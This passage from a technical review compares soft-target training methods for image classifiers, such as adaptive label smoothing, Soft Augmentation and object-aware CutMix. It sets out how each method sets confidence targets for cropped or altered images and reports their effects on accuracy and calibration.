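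The method also needs a box around each object, and only 38% of ImageNet's training images have one. With hard labels and the full training set, a ResNet-50 reached 76.9%, so the missing boxes lowered accuracy more than the new labels did.

### Small objects in full view

An object's share of the crop is a poor measure of how recognisable it is. A bird that fills 4% of a crop may be in full view and easy to name, but its target is 0.04. A patch of plain brown fur that fills the whole crop has a target of 1, although it could belong to many animals.

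The trained network's confidence seems to follow object size as intended. Objects fill 49% of an average validation image, close to the network's mean confidence of 0.48. Krothapalli and Abbott say they want confidence to reflect the object's size rather than the classifier's accuracy because that makes it easier to explain. But a system that uses confidence to decide whether to act needs the probability that the label is right, which the object's size does not provide.

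The method did much worse on Open Images, which has about seven objects per picture. Accuracy fell from 55.2% with hard labels to 39.2%, and mean confidence was only 0.055. Many of the objects are probably small, so their targets would have been close to zero.

With few classes, the right class can end up with a lower target than each wrong class. If there are ten classes and the object fills 5% of the crop, the right class has a target of 0.05 and each wrong class has about 0.11. Krothapalli and Abbott recommend mixing in hard labels in such cases.

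### Targets from the visible share of the image

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, base the target on how much of the original image the crop keeps, so it does not depend on the object's size and needs no boxes. The target for the right class is

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})(1 - v)^k$$

Here $v$ is the visible fraction of the image, $p_{\min}$ is the chance of guessing right, and $k$ sets the shape of the curve. The wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The target is 1 when the whole image is visible and $p_{\min}$ when none of it is.

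The main experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 32 × 32 pixel images in 100 classes, so $p_{\min}$ is 0.01. A crop is a 32-pixel window that slides off the image and shows black beyond the image's edge. Sliding the window 16 pixels to one side leaves half the image visible. With $k = 2$, the target is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.5², or 0.75. If the window also slides 16 pixels up, $v$ is 0.25 and the target is 1 − 0.99 × 0.75², or 0.44.

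The target confidence falls slowly at first. At $v = 0.9$ it is still 0.99, whereas a straight line ($k = 1$) would give 0.90. A network therefore learns to stay confident when a little of the edge is missing and to become less confident only when much of the image is missing.

Ordinary CIFAR training shifts the crop window by at most four pixels in each direction, which keeps at least 77% of the image. When Liu and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 16 pixels with hard labels, a ResNet-18's error rose from 20.8% to about 23%. With soft targets, the error fell to 18.3%, even though some shifts exceeded 16 pixels. That version also gave crops with low targets less weight in the loss. A fixed amount of label smoothing reduced the error only to 19.5%.

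### How well people recognise partly visible objects

Liu and colleagues chose the shape of the curve to resemble human performance in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017). In that experiment, people saw randomly chosen parts of 325 objects for between 25 and 150 milliseconds and classified each object as an animal, chair, face, fruit or vehicle.

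The last column of this table applies the formula with $k = 2$ and a guessing rate of 20%, to match the five categories.

| Share of the object visible | Human accuracy | Target from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.35 |

People did clearly better than the formula predicts. A larger $k$ would raise the curve, but no single value fits both results, because matching the 35% result takes a $k$ of about 3 and matching the 10% result takes about 6. The experiment supports a curve that falls slowly at first and then quickly, but not the particular targets.

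The human results also depend on the task. Accuracy on partly visible objects fell sharply when a noise pattern followed the picture and interrupted processing. It was higher when the missing parts lay behind a visible black surface than when they were absent. Telling 100 categories apart should also take more evidence than telling five apart, so the right curve for CIFAR-100 might be lower.

Tang and colleagues tested networks on the same pictures as people. The networks matched people on whole objects but did worse whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. Training AlexNet further on the whole objects did not help when little was visible. Training on partly hidden objects, as in Soft Augmentation, is a more direct way to improve recognition of them.

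### Results of Soft Augmentation

For the main calibration test, Liu and colleagues combined soft cropping with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, to each training image. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet's ECE fell from 4.86% to 1.76%, and its error fell from 18.6% to 14.2%. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the soft targets.

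Their ImageNet results do separate the two parts. They used RandAugment, a similar method that applies several random changes. They measured ResNet-50's ECE on the ordinary validation images and on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2.

| Training | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.11% | 9.91% |
| RandAugment | 4.09% | 8.84% |
| Soft cropping | 3.17% | 3.24% |
| Both | 2.78% | 3.18% |

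Soft cropping alone lowered ECE more than RandAugment did, especially on ImageNet-V2. With soft cropping, ECE is almost the same on both sets, although accuracy is about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2. Either confidence fell as much as accuracy, or the network went from underconfident to overconfident. Only the signed gaps between confidence and accuracy would show which.

To test accuracy on partly hidden objects, Liu and colleagues covered ImageNet photographs with randomly placed square patches. With 80% of the image covered, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 3.42% with ordinary training to 18.98% with both soft cropping and RandAugment. Calibration also improved, but they measured it only on unaltered photographs, so the results don't show whether confidence falls by the right amount as more of an object is hidden.

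### Targets that ignore where the object is

The Soft Augmentation formula applies the same curve to every image and takes into account only the share of the image that is visible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a tiger may be recognisable from a small area of stripes, while a small piece of a cloak could be from almost any item of clothing.

The position of the object matters too. In the 400 × 400 pixel picture from the section on cropped test sets, the object fills a 200 × 200 box at the left edge. The table gives the right class's target for four crops of this picture, assuming 100 classes and $k = 2$. The last column applies the same curve to the fraction of the object that is visible instead of the fraction of the image.

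| Crop | Adaptive smoothing | Soft Augmentation | Curve on the object's visible fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The object's box exactly | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of the object, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Right half, without the object | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Soft Augmentation gives the half without the object a higher target than the crop that shows the whole object. Adaptive smoothing gets those two right but gives the whole picture a low target. The targets in the last column avoid both mistakes, but they still treat every quarter of a dog as equally informative, and computing them requires the object's location.

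### Finding the object automatically

Software can now outline most objects without hand-drawn boxes. *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used a segmentation model, SAM3, to outline the labelled object in each training image. Processing the 100,000 small images of Tiny ImageNet took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. SAM3 failed to outline anything in only 1.6% of ImageNet images.

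They used the outlines to correct the labels in CutMix. In 17% of its mixed images, CutMix assigns part of the label to an object that is not visible. Usually this happens because the pasted rectangle contains only background, and the absent object then gets an average of 15% of the label. Less often, the rectangle covers the object in the other photograph, and the hidden object still gets an average of 45% of the label.

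One version of the correction divides the label by the fraction of each object that remains visible. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are those fractions for objects A and B, the target for A is

$$\lambda = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}$$

A distant beagle in full view has $f_A = 1$ and a half-covered car has $f_B = 0.5$, so the targets are 0.67 for the beagle and 0.33 for the car. This avoids the objection about small objects. Another version, which counts visible pixels, would give most of the label to the car if it were much larger than the beagle.

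The version based on fractions raised average accuracy across six combinations of vision transformer and dataset from 74.0% with CutMix to 75.9%. The version based on pixels gave the best calibration, lowering average ECE from 8.75% to 3.27% for the transformers and from 9.08% to 4.27% for ResNets, all on ordinary test images.

Part of this gain comes from reversing the increase in calibration error that CutMix causes. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.4% without mixing, 11.8% with CutMix and 5.9% with the pixel-based correction.

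The corrected labels also don't train a network to be less confident when little of an object is visible. The two targets always add up to 1, so if a tenth of the beagle is visible and the other photograph contributes no object, $\lambda$ is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and "beagle" still has a target of 1. Lowering confidence on such images would require assigning some of the label to the other classes, as Soft Augmentation does.

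Yun and colleagues instead take the targets from a stronger classifier, which estimates class probabilities for each cell of a 15 × 15 grid over the photograph. Each training crop gets a target based on the cells it covers, so a crop of the barn behind the ox can have "barn" as its main label. Training with these targets raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. For crops outside the object's box, the highest class probability in the target averaged just under 0.6. This is lower than the 1 of a hard label but still high for a crop without the labelled object, perhaps because some of these crops show other objects and the stronger classifier also uses context.

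A network can also supply its own targets. In *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) update each image's target with the network's predictions during training. This lowered the ECE of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 by more than 60%. But each photograph has one target for all its crops, so a crop of the lawn gets the same target as a clear view of the dog.

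### Soft targets for other kinds of damage

The same idea could apply to noise, blur or rotation, with lower targets for stronger changes. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* tested this with some targets based on human accuracy on altered images and others based on another network's accuracy or on a formula like the one for Soft Augmentation.

The table shows results for CIFAR-100. Robustness is the average accuracy over 19 corruptions at five severities. The soft targets in the last row come from the formula with $k = 2$ and fall to the guessing rate for the strongest changes.

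| Change to training images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft targets | Robustness, hard labels | Robustness, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 76.6% | 78.0% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Random erasing | 75.7% | 76.2% | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.9% | 68.7% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| TrivialAugment | 80.2% | 79.7% | 62.6% | 60.0% |

Soft targets for random crops made the network more accurate on clean images but less accurate on corrupted ones. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. With random erasing, which covers part of the image, soft targets raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by half a percentage point, about twice the typical variation between training runs, but lowered it slightly on Tiny ImageNet. With Gaussian noise, the differences on CIFAR-100 were within that variation.

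Soft targets helped when training used only one of TrivialAugment's image changes, but the benefit disappeared as training included more of them. Softening the targets only for the three changes that had benefited most did not help either. Milder softening, with no target below 0.7, did about as well as hard labels. Varied training images probably already prevent overfitting, which leaves little for soft targets to improve.

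Combining several soft changes can also lower the targets too far. The study multiplies the targets when more than one change affects an image, so three changes with targets of 0.75 give a combined target of 0.42. Krothapalli and Abbott saw a more extreme failure when they combined adaptive smoothing with CutMix: accuracy fell to 44.2% and mean confidence to 0.095.

The study suggests that low targets may also make it harder for a network to learn that a damaged object is still the same object. If a person can still recognise a beagle in a noisy photograph, the network should learn to do so too, and a target of 0.4 gives it a weaker training signal. A low target makes more sense for a crop that shows only lawn. The study did not measure calibration, so soft targets may still improve confidence on corrupted images even where they reduce accuracy.
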